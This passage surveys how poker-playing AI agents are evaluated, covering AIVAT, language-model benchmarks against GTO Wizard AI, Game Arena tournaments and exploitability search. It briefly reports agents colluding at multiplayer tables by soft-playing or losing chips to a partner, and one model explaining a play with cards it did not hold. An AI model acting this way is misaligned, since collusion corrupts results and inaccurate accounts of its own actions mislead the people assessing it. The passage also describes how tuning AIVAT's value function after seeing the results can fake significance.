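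The calculation does not use Ben's strategy. Calling and folding are worth the same to him against his opponent's strategy, so the answer is 4/3 however often he calls. This probably explains a result that surprised Burch and colleagues. When two copies of an equilibrium program played Leduc hold'em, knowing just one player's strategy removed 99.8% of the standard deviation, almost as much as knowing both.

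AIVAT is unbiased because each of its parts is unbiased. The corrections average to zero for any value function if the probabilities are correct. Averaging over the player's possible hands adds no bias because the opponent's actions cannot depend on cards the opponent has not seen.

In no-limit hold'em, the value function is only approximate. Burch and colleagues took theirs from a drastically simplified game that did not distinguish between most card situations, and tested it on a million hands between two copies of one program. Each player started with 100 big blinds. The last column is calculated from their figures using the earlier sample-size formula.

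| Method | Standard deviation, in big blinds per hand | Hands for a margin of 5 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT, averaged over possible hands | 8.0 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 25,000 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to a little under a third, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. The reduction was almost as large against a much stronger program.

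Better value estimates can reduce variance further. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a median 54-fold reduction for 15 language-model agents over 71,439 hands. When the estimates are poor, using more knowledge of the players' strategies can make results noisier. Burch and colleagues matched an equilibrium program against one that called or raised at random in Leduc. Correcting for both players' choices left more variation than correcting only for the equilibrium player's, because the value function assumed equilibrium play and so its corrections for the random player added noise.

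An evaluator seldom knows a language model's action probabilities, but can use the opponent's instead if the opponent is a program with a known strategy. Provost and colleagues report AIVAT scores this way in the GTO Wizard Benchmark.

### Pluribus and values chosen after the fact

The best-known use of AIVAT is the evaluation of Pluribus, which played 10,000 hands of six-player hold'em against five professionals at a time. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report a raw loss of 70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. After adjustment with AIVAT, the result was a win of 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. The adjusted win is statistically significant in a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was better than break-even, but just misses significance in a two-sided test.

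News reports did not always make the adjustment clear. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* said that Pluribus won money, and TechSpot reported winnings of "a virtual $48,000", which is 48 mbb/hand over 10,000 hands with a $100 big blind. In actual chips, Pluribus lost about $70,000.

Kim and Sandholm show how an adjustment that turns a loss into a win could go wrong. The proof that any value function gives unbiased results assumes that nobody chose the function by looking at the results. The player who was all-in with an 80% chance of winning lost 50 chips. An evaluator who already knows this could claim that winning was worth 1,000 chips and losing was worth 0. The average value is then 800, and the adjusted result is −50 + 800 = +750. Had the player won, the same values would have given 50 − (1,000 − 800) = −150. The average over both outcomes is still +30, but only if the evaluator settled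 on the values before the cards came.

Kim and Sandholm did this systematically with the Pluribus hands. They first had a computer adjust the value of every situation in the data to make the results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, Pluribus included, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible because they were playing for one another's chips. Next they tuned the values separately for each player and each desired conclusion, and could make every player look like a significant winner or a significant loser on the same hands. The probability of such results arising by chance appeared to be less than one in 10^60.

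They propose finalizing the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published AIVAT result that broke this rule, and they say that the original Pluribus evaluation was correct. But a reader can check that an evaluator followed the rule only if she can show when she finalized the function.

Kim and Sandholm also propose estimating the uncertainty of each hand's adjusted result and giving uncertain hands less weight, because a value function is more reliable in some situations than in others. On the Pluribus data, this lowered the standard error from 99 to 75 mbb/hand, which is equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands for the same precision.

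That reduction is relative to Kim and Sandholm's own method with equal weights, which did worse than counting chips. Compared with the raw standard error of 88, the reduction is about 27%. Neither version comes near the 25 that the original evaluation achieved, because Kim and Sandholm did not have Pluribus's action probabilities and could correct only for the cards. Unequal weights can also introduce a bias if the uncertain hands tend to be those that a player wins or loses. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at about 3 mbb/hand, which is small compared with the reduction in error.

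### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators can also mislead themselves by stopping a match when the score looks good. A 95% margin of error is valid for a match whose length was set in advance. In a simulation by Li, Chen and Huang, evaluators who checked repeatedly and stopped at the first significant result declared a difference 61% of the time when none existed.

Their solution combines AIVAT with a confidence sequence, a wider margin of error that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it. The value function can improve during the match, as long as the values used for each hand come only from earlier hands. This satisfies Kim and Sandholm's rule for each hand.

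With this method, adjusting the results reduced the number of hands needed to reach a set precision by a median factor of 74. That precision was only ±1 big blind per hand, or ±100 bb/100, which is twenty times a strong professional's edge. The guarantee is also approximate and becomes exact only as the number of hands grows. A stricter version is valid for any number of hands, but it has to allow for the largest result a hand could produce. In no-limit hold'em, that result is so large that AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of only 1.37.

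### What one hand's score can show

AIVAT estimates an agent's average winnings and does not by itself show whether any single decision was good. This is clearest when the evaluator knows the agent's strategy. For example, an agent might check a hand 95% of the time, which is worth 4.0 big blinds, and go all-in the other 5%, which is worth −2.5. Its average is 0.95 × 4.0 − 0.05 × 2.5 = 3.675. With accurate values, AIVAT's estimate is 3.675 whether the agent checks or goes all-in, because it treats the choice between them as luck. The blunder of going all-in lowers this average, but the estimate does not identify the hand where it happened.

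If the evaluator knows only the opponent's strategy, the blunder does lower the score of the hand in which it occurs. But that score also reflects the agent's other decisions in the hand and any errors in the value function. Those errors can be large in a single hand, although they cancel over thousands of hands.

DIVAT scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on cards the player could not see. Zinkevich and colleagues describe a hand in which Alice, with a pair of jacks, checked and called on the river and lost to Bob's three sixes. They call her check insightful because she lost one big bet less than she would have by following the usual play of betting and then calling a raise. If Bob had held a weaker hand than Alice's and would have called a bet with it, the same check would have cost her money, even though she would have had the same information.

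Adjusted scores are more useful for diagnosis when an evaluator averages them over one kind of decision. Billings and Kan split Rao's match by betting round and found that he was losing 0.08 small bets per hand before the flop, more than most professionals win overall. The match log showed that this was because he was folding about 16% of his hands before the flop, giving up his blind each time.

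## Playing matches against a reference opponent and against other models

Removing luck makes a match result more precise, but the result still depends on the opponent. Researchers have tested language models against a program that plays close to equilibrium and against one another, and the two kinds of test have ranked some of the same models differently.

### What a loss to an equilibrium player means

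An agent's long-run loss to an equilibrium opponent is the sum of its EV losses, so a match measures that sum without scoring each decision.

The loss is also a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If an equilibrium program wins 16 bb/100 from an agent, at least one opponent can win that much, and an opponent that knew the agent's strategy could win more.

In hold'em the reference opponent is only close to equilibrium, so an agent may profit from its mistakes. For several years the usual reference was Slumbot, which its creator, Eric Jackson, opened to other researchers in 2021. Provost and colleagues object that its limited set of bets makes it exploitable and that its public interface has no strong method for removing luck from the results. Maugin and Cazenave's model beat Slumbot by 13.4 bb/100, but it may have done so by betting in ways that Slumbot handles badly, so the result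 does not show that the model plays closer to equilibrium than Slumbot does.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published results for language models playing against a stronger reference opponent, GTO Wizard AI. Each model played 5,000 hands, with stacks reset to 200 big blinds before each one. The prompt included the opponent's name and an instruction to maximise expected value against it. The models had no calculators or other tools. Testing them all cost $5,208, including $1,915 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

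The table gives a selection of the results in bb/100. The luck-adjusted figures are AIVAT scores.

| Agent | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Actual chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
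| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished their matches with more chips than they started with. GTO Wizard advertises on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no major language model has won, but for these two models that is true only after adjusting for luck.

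The top five results are too close to rank. The gap between GPT-5.3 at its highest setting and Claude Opus 4.5 is 6.2 bb/100, with a standard error of √(3.04² + 5.13²) ≈ 6.0, so it is about half the size needed for significance at the 95% level. Confirming the 1.8 bb/100 gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 at their highest settings, if it is real, would take about 136,000 hands per model and cost about $80,000. The benchmark does separate GPT-5.3 from both Gemini models in the table.

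Readers can easily miss this because the figure after the ± sign in Provost and colleagues' summary table is one standard error for the GPT-5 models but about two for most of the others. This section uses their detailed table, which reports errors the same way for all the agents.

The results also do not show that Grok 4 did better than an agent that folds every hand, although its match took 315 hours of computing time.

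Provost and colleagues stress how quickly OpenAI's models improved, with losses falling from 136.2 to 16 bb/100 in two years and nine months. Much of the gain seems to come from letting the model reason before it acts. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning and 17.8 with it.

### Misread cards and predictable openings

GPT-5.3 made suit errors in about 2% of its hands, and these usually began before the flop and continued through the rest of the hand. All the models made such mistakes, and Claude Opus 4.6 once explained a play by describing cards it did not hold.

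Provost and colleagues think that misreading explains only some of the losses, and arithmetic supports this. GPT-5.3 lost 0.16 big blinds per hand. If the 2% of hands it misread accounted for all of that, it would have to lose an average of 8 big blinds on each one, which is far too much for a mistake about whether two cards share a suit.

The models also mix their actions too little. Provost and colleagues charted what GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GTO Wizard AI did with each possible starting hand. The language models seemed to pick the best play for each hand without considering the other hands they might have held.

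The overall pattern in such a chart is more reliable than the entry for any single hand. In 5,000 hands, a player opens the betting with a particular suited hand, such as the ace and king of one suit, only seven or eight times. In about one chart out of five, a model that raises that hand 80% of the time would appear to always raise it.

Failing to mix actions hardly affects the benchmark score because, as Provost and colleagues write, a match against a fixed opponent "only evaluates EV mistakes".

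GTO Wizard also sells poker training built around this program, so it gains if the program looks unbeatable. *GTO Wizard Review 2026*, by Pitt and Robinson, calls the product the industry's leading tool for learning equilibrium play, on a page that offers readers a discount on it. Outsiders can play against the program but cannot inspect its strategy, and the main published evidence of its strength is its win over Slumbot. One group soon ran its own matches against the program.

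### PokerSkill, and what a score belongs to

Li and colleagues ran matches against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026 and added two newer models. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/hand (13.2 bb/100) and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 170 mbb/hand. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they do not show how close the best current models come to equilibrium play.

Li and colleagues find it paradoxical that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 lost more than GPT-5.3. They suggest that a model that reasons for longer may consider more factors without identifying which should be decisive. But the differences are only 18 and 10 mbb/hand, and the standard errors of the individual results are about 30, so the differences may be due to chance.

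In the main experiment, a program called PokerSkill sat between the game and the model. Before each decision, PokerSkill works out what kind of hand the model holds and matches the betting so far to one of about 60 patterns. It then looks up advice that poker experts wrote for that case. It also gives each type of hand a betting budget. A middling pair, for example, can call one or two bets but not three. The model chooses among the actions that remain.

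The table shows losses in mbb/hand, with one standard error.

| Agent | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| PokerSkill's rules with no model | n/a | 132 ± 19 |

The improvement is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7.

In the last row, PokerSkill's rules with no language model lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 did without the rules. The combination lost 75 mbb/hand less than either, so GPT-5.5 contributed something that the rules lacked. It is uncertain how much it contributed, because the version without a model took the first action on PokerSkill's list. A better fixed rule for choosing among the permitted actions might have closed part of the gap.

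The loss of 57 mbb/hand is therefore a score for the whole system, and much of that system's knowledge came from people who had studied solvers. Someone choosing a system needs that score, but someone asking what GPT-5.5 can do needs the 132 figure. To see what each part contributes, an evaluator has to test the model alone, the software alone and the two together.

Li and colleagues also point out that all three combinations lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did (194 mbb/hand). With ordinary prompts, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also lost less than Slumbot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, and Slumbot's figure comes from a 2022 match.

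Extra software can also make a model play worse. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on a contest for language-model agents, describes an agent that won 25% of its matches in a social game. Its win rate fell to 16.7% when its team added a module for memory and deduction, and rose to 45% only after they trained the model to use the module.

Some contests control for this by holding the model constant. In one track of an open poker tournament run by dev.fun (2026), every entrant used the same language model, so only the surrounding software differed. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, has models write poker programs, which then play six-player games against one another. Claude 4 Sonnet came first, but that result reflects programming ability as well as knowledge of poker.

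### Ten models in Kaggle Game Arena

On 2 February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced poker and Werewolf tournaments between language models, with three days of broadcasts and commentary by professionals. The broadcast poker event was a knockout, but the analysis by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues uses a much larger round robin, in which each of ten models played 20,000 hands against every other model, for 900,000 hands in total.

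Unlike in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, the models could learn about their opponents. They played in blocks of 100 hands and could read the full record of the block so far, including both players' private cards from every earlier hand, even if it ended in a fold.

The table gives each model's result in bb/100 and what it did in the big blind when its opponent opened with a raise. The last column repeats the luck-adjusted results of the three models that also appear in the GTO Wizard Benchmark.

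| Model | Game Arena | Re-raised | Folded | Against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 35% | 8% | |
| o3 | +29.7 | 34% | 22% | |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 57% | 13% | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12% | 23% | −22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 16% | 14% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 16% | 34% | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 29% | 24% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 6% | 44% | −30.1 |
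| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 31% | 23% | |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 18% | 21% | |

GPT-5.2 won clearly and had a winning record against every opponent. Grok 4 finished third, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although it lost far more than either of them to GTO Wizard AI. Stack sizes, prompts and possibly reasoning settings differed between the tests, so the reversal could have several causes. Grok 4 re-raised more than half the time, which may be one of them. Re-raising that often wins chips from opponents who fold too much, but a near-equilibrium opponent would call or raise often enough to make this unprofitable.

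### How weak opponents shape a ranking

The models' wins and losses in a round robin sum to zero. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the combined losses of the four losing models. It lost an average of 94.9 bb/100 to each of its nine opponents, which raised their overall results by about 10.5 bb/100 on average. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each received an average share, it made up most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's profit and exceeded Gemini 3 Flash's entire profit.

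Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that its high total came from large margins in favourable pairings.

For example, suppose an equilibrium player wins 10 bb/100 against an aggressive player and 20 against a very weak one, for an average of +15. The aggressive player wins 100 against the weak one, so its average is (100 − 10) / 2 = +45. The aggressive player finishes first even though it loses to the equilibrium player, and it would finish last without the weak player.

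Exploiting weak play is a skill, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave the models a record of earlier hands to test it. But high total winnings do not show that a model adapted to its opponents, because its initial style may have happened to suit them. An evaluator could check by comparing the model's winnings early and late in the 100-hand blocks, since a model that learns from its opponents should do better towards the end.

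Chip results and match wins can also differ. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. It raised 98% of the time when it opened the betting, and the Gemini models folded their big blinds more often than any other model, so it probably won many small pots from them.

### Ratings, cycles and copies

Tournament organisers often summarise results with a rating. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a single number R and predicts results from the difference:

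probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A player rated 200 points higher should win 76% of the time. Ratings work well when the players have a consistent order of strength, but one number per player cannot represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts even matches between them.

Such cycles are natural in poker. An aggressive player can beat one who folds too much, the player who folds too much can beat one who calls too much and never raises, and the player who calls too much can beat the aggressive player by calling the bluffs.

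Adding an exact copy of B to the cycle of 80% wins would raise A's average to 60% and lower C's to 40%. Schmid warned about this effect, which a company could cause unintentionally by entering several similar models.

*Reevaluating openended evaluation of large language models* examines whether models that keep raising their Elo ratings are improving at all the skills that matter. As an alternative to Elo, it treats the evaluation itself as a game and derives ratings from that game's equilibrium, a method Game Arena uses for Werewolf. Another response is to report more than one number, as *Poker Arena* does with a nine-part profile that covers skills such as choosing bet sizes and using one's position at the table.

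### Smaller poker tournaments

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (results dated December 2025) put 17 models at ten-seat tables for 20,000 hands. The models started each 100-hand game with 100 big blinds, carried their chips over from hand to hand, and could not buy more. Vals AI first had ten models play the same ten sets of shuffles in ten different seating orders to balance the luck.

Vals AI rated the models with TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. An unexpected result moves the estimate more than an expected one. TrueSkill can handle games with many players, but Vals AI gave it only the order in which the models finished. Winning a game by one chip therefore counts the same as winning everyone's chips, so a model that plays cautiously to stay in the game can outrank one that wins more chips on average.

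GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1,132, on a scale where a typical model scores about 1,000, and Gemini 3 Flash came third. GPT-5.1 had placed seven positions below its predecessor, GPT-5. That gap may reflect noise more than a difference between the models, since each model played in only about 118 of the 200 ten-seat games. Vals AI warns that 100-hand games are extremely noisy and that the winner under one seating went out early under another.

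The page also compares how several models played the same pair of aces, with results ranging from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. It praises the most profitable line for "excellent value extraction". But the opponents did not act the same way each time, so the profits do not show which model played the aces best.

Results can also be distorted at tables with more than two players, where two agents can gain by going easy on each other. Softmax checks the six-player games on its poker ladder for this soft play and for players who lose chips to a partner on purpose. It reports what it finds but does not change the scores.

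PokerBattle, held in 2025, ranked nine models by money alone. According to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*, each started with $100,000 and played 3,799 hands over a week. OpenAI's o3 finished with $136,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $133,641 and Grok with $128,796, while Llama 4 lost everything. If the standard deviation is 20 big blinds per hand, a typical figure for no-limit hold'em, the 95% margin of error after 3,799 hands is about 64 big blinds per 100 hands. A tournament of this size can identify a disastrous player but is too short to rank the top three.

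### Werewolf and the problem of teams

In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, eight players secretly receive roles. Two are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim each night. The other six make up the village. They include a seer, who can learn other players' roles, and a doctor, who can protect someone. Each day the survivors debate and vote to remove a suspect. The village wins if it removes both werewolves.

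A model's win rate in this game depends heavily on its role, and two models with very different abilities can have the same overall win rate. Suppose werewolves win 65% of games between average players. An average model is a werewolf a quarter of the time, so it wins 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 35% = 42.5% of its games. A model that is very good at lying might win 80% of its games as a werewolf but only 30% for the village, which also gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30% = 42.5%.

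Real imbalances can be larger. *MINDGAMES* reports that in Secret Mafia, a similar six-player game, one team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%. The agent won 88% to 96% of its games as a member of the mafia.

Teammates also affect the result. A villager who correctly identifies a werewolf can still lose if the others vote for someone else, and a poor player can win because a teammate was persuasive. Assigning teams at random averages out these effects over many games, but it also reduces each player's influence on the result, so evaluators need more games to detect a difference in skill.

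Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 31,472 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, with positive contributions in every role, while GPT-5 mini's were clearly negative in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast contributed negatively as the seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these two struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* uses a simpler method, giving each model a separate Elo rating for each role.

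Even a rating for one role combines several skills. A werewolf may win by lying well or because the villagers missed an obvious contradiction, so *WOLF* scores individual statements. Its werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When other players accused someone of deception, they were right 71–73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was only about 52%, so they missed many lies.

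### When opponents break the rules

The MindGames contest, part of the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, drew 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents played 29,571 games of four kinds, and the organisers rated the agents with the TrueSkill system. A general track had three of the games: Codenames, a word-association game; Colonel Blotto, in which players secretly divide troops among battlefields; and a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. The team In2AI won that track with a small model it had trained on the games, ahead of a rival that used GPT-5 without extra training.

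The ranking for the fourth game, Secret Mafia, is harder to interpret because 444 of its 882 final-stage games contained at least one invalid action, such as an attempt to protect a player who was already out. A few agents caused an unusually large share of these errors. *MINDGAMES* concludes that an agent could rise in the ranking by lying or reasoning well, but also by surviving other players' errors. The share of games with errors was 39% in Codenames, 8.5% in Colonel Blotto and zero in the prisoner's dilemma, where the software replaced any invalid move with a default one.

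*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* estimates both how often each model's games end early through timeouts or repeated invalid moves and how well the model does in games that finish properly. Discarding the games that end early would not be enough, because following the rules is part of playing well and the longest, most complicated games may be the most likely to end this way. The paper applies its method to about 38,000 two-player matches between 57 models and some human players.

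## Searching for an opponent that beats the agent

A match against an equilibrium player cannot reveal frequency mistakes. To find out how much an agent could lose, an evaluator has to look for the opponent that wins the most from it. A computer can find that opponent exactly in a small game, but in a large one it can only search for a good approximation.

### Computing an exact best response

If the evaluator knows the agent's whole strategy, the agent's choices become chance events with known probabilities, like the dealer's in blackjack, and only the opponent still has decisions to make. The computer starts with the opponent's last decisions. At each of the opponent's information sets, it works out how likely the agent is to hold each hand, given how the agent has acted. It averages the result of each action over those hands and keeps the action with the best average. It then uses those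 values to solve the decision before, and so on back to the start of the game.

Suppose Anna is the agent in Kuhn poker and Ben is her opponent. She never bets with the jack, bets with the queen half the time and always bets with the king. If she checks and Ben bets, she folds the jack and calls with the queen half the time. In 12 hands, each of the six possible deals comes up twice on average. The table gives Ben's average result, in chips, for each action at his six information sets.

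| Ben's card | Anna's action | Anna's cards, in 12 hands | Ben checks or folds | Ben bets or calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets | 1 queen, 2 kings | −1 | −2 |
| Jack | Checks | 1 queen | −1 | −1/2 |
| Queen | Bets | 2 kings | −1 | −2 |
| Queen | Checks | 2 jacks | 1 | 1 |
| King | Bets | 1 queen | −1 | 2 |
| King | Checks | 2 jacks, 1 queen | 1 | 7/6 |

Ben's best response takes the better action in each row. Over 12 hands, he wins 3 × (−1) − 1/2 + 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 + 2 + 3 × 7/6 = 2 chips, or 1/6 of a chip per hand. The game is worth 1/18 to Ben at equilibrium, so Anna's exploitability in this seat is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9. When Anna could hold any of several cards, Ben must choose one action for all of them. Otherwise, the result could overstate how much she can lose.

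Researchers still use this calculation on new programs when the game is small enough. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model write game-playing programs and computed their exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice. Adding a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from their actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice, apparently because a worst-case opponent can mislead such guesses. These figures measure the programs' play, not the language model's.

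Computing an exact best response requires going through every situation in the game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker. They call it barely feasible for limit hold'em, and no computer could finish it for no-limit hold'em.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling avoided this problem in 2016 by working out a response only in the situations that come up during play. Their program, local best response (LBR), plays ordinary hands against the agent, but at any point it can look up what the agent would do with every possible hand.

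LBR uses this to track the agent's range. At the start of a hand, it treats every hand the agent could have been dealt as equally likely. After each of the agent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the agent takes that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. If the agent always raises a pair of aces but raises a pair of sevens only a quarter of the time, a raise multiplies the odds of aces relative to sevens by four.

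To choose its own action, LBR looks one step ahead. It allows for the agent folding to a bet, but otherwise assumes that both players will check or call until the end. Folding is worth 0, and the other options are worth

call = w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

bet = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + bet) − (1 − w′) × bet]

Here w is LBR's chance of winning against the agent's whole range, f is the chance that the agent folds to the bet, and w′ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands the agent does not fold. The bet formula applies when LBR has nothing to call. Otherwise LBR also risks the amount it must call.

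Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and LBR has a 30% chance of winning. Checking costs nothing and is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 big blinds. If the agent folds 70% of its range to a bet of 10, and LBR beats only 10% of the remaining hands, betting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 4.9, so LBR bluffs. If the agent folded only half its range and LBR still beat 10% of the remaining hands, the bluff would be worth 1.5 and LBR would check.

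Although LBR's assumption about later play is crude, LBR follows the rules and cannot see the agent's cards. Its average winnings therefore cannot exceed those of the true best response, so they are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

### The poker bots of 2016

Lisý and Bowling tested two older University of Alberta programs, both called Hyperborean. They also tested Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition. The table gives LBR's winnings in big blinds per hand.

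| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Also bet the pot or go all-in, on the turn and river | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes in every round | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes on the turn and river | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 |

Every program could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand, over four times the 0.75 that a player loses by always folding. This result applies to older programs that followed a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game, and does not show how exploitable later programs are.

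Giving LBR more freedom sometimes made it do worse, because it bets too much too early. Lisý and Bowling illustrate this with an agent that always calls. The best response to this agent waits until the river, then goes all-in whenever it is more likely than not to win. It bets half its hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so with stacks of 200 big blinds it gains ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, and gains only 34 big blinds per hand. When Lisý and Bowling made LBR wait until the turn, it gained 49.

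LBR can also miss a weakness completely. Another program treated every hand separately but was built with only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in. When LBR was limited to the same two sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact best response with those sizes would have won 0.09. With 56 sizes on the turn and river, LBR won 2.40 big blinds per hand.

The top three programs had finished the competition almost level, so their match results did not reveal such large weaknesses. Their rivals had no access to their strategies and were not designed to look for flaws. They were also approximating an equilibrium in a simplified game, so they probably seldom used the most damaging bets. LBR, by contrast, used the exact probability that its opponent held each hand. The two measures also ranked the programs differently, since Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to LBR.

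Timbers and colleagues measured this gap in small games, where they could compute the best response exactly. In Leduc, a program very close to equilibrium won 0.72 chips per game from a poor learned agent, about 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, the share was more than 80%. The same kind of opponent can therefore reveal much more of an agent's weakness in one game than in another.

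### Training an opponent

LBR's assumption about later play was designed for poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They kept the agent's strategy fixed and trained a neural network to win as much as possible from the agent, using a search through possible continuations. The search works without access to the agent's actual cards, sampling possible hands with the probabilities implied by the agent's strategy.

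The exploiter reached 93% of the exact exploitability of poor learned agents in Leduc and 97% in Liar's Dice. In two-player hold'em, it reached 99% against an agent that acted at random, compared with 65% for LBR. Against an agent that always called, the learned exploiter reached 69%, while LBR reached 99% because its assumption about later play was exactly right. An evaluator can therefore run several searches and use the highest lower bound, after checking it on new hands in case it was highest only by luck.

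Training an exploiter requires a lot of computation. In Leduc it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation. For the largest games, Timbers and colleagues ran 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

They also tested the method on strong learned agents in Go and chess, which have no hidden information, but the results show how hard such a search is to interpret. In Go, the exploiter learned to beat the agent no matter how many continuations the agent examined before each move, though learning took longer when the agent examined more. It won by steering the game towards a final position that the agent misjudged under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win. An evaluator should therefore look at how an exploiter wins before concluding that the agent plays badly.

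In chess, the exploiter beat an early version of the agent but none of the versions trained at least twice as long. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. If so, its failure is only weak evidence that those versions had no exploitable flaw.

The same doubt applies to *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trained exploiters against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters won about 1.0 units per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. Solly had probably improved, but every exploiter trained for the same million steps, so part of the drop may only mean that the later versions were harder to learn against.

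### Exploiters in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them all at once. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) studied a version without negotiation. To test an agent, the researchers played one exploiter against six copies of it. A seventh copy would win about 14% of games (one in seven), while the strongest exploiters won 48%.

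The exploiter looks one turn ahead, as LBR does. It samples possible orders for itself and the other six players, uses a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting positions, and chooses the orders with the highest average value.

How exploitable an agent looks depends heavily on the exploiter. For one agent, the measured exploitability was 0.01 when a simple exploiter sampled the other players' orders once per turn, and 0.13 when it sampled them four times. An exploiter that also used the agent's own neural networks raised it to 0.34. As the agents trained, the simple exploiters did worse, which on its own would suggest steady progress, but the strongest exploiters did about as well as before.

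Anthony and colleagues also warn that low exploitability on the simple test doesn't guarantee strong play. All the copies could follow a fixed script and join forces against any player who departed from it. A lone exploiter would do badly, even if none of the copies could play the game well. This cannot happen in a two-player game, where the agent has no allies.

### What changes with a language model

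LBR can look up a poker program's action probabilities, but an evaluator has to estimate a language model's by asking the same question many times. If the model reasons before it acts, its choice also depends on the reasoning it generates. On the turn in hold'em, LBR would have to consider 1,035 hands that the model could hold. With 20 queries per hand, it would need 20,700 queries to evaluate a single bet, and more than a million to compare all 56 bet sizes.

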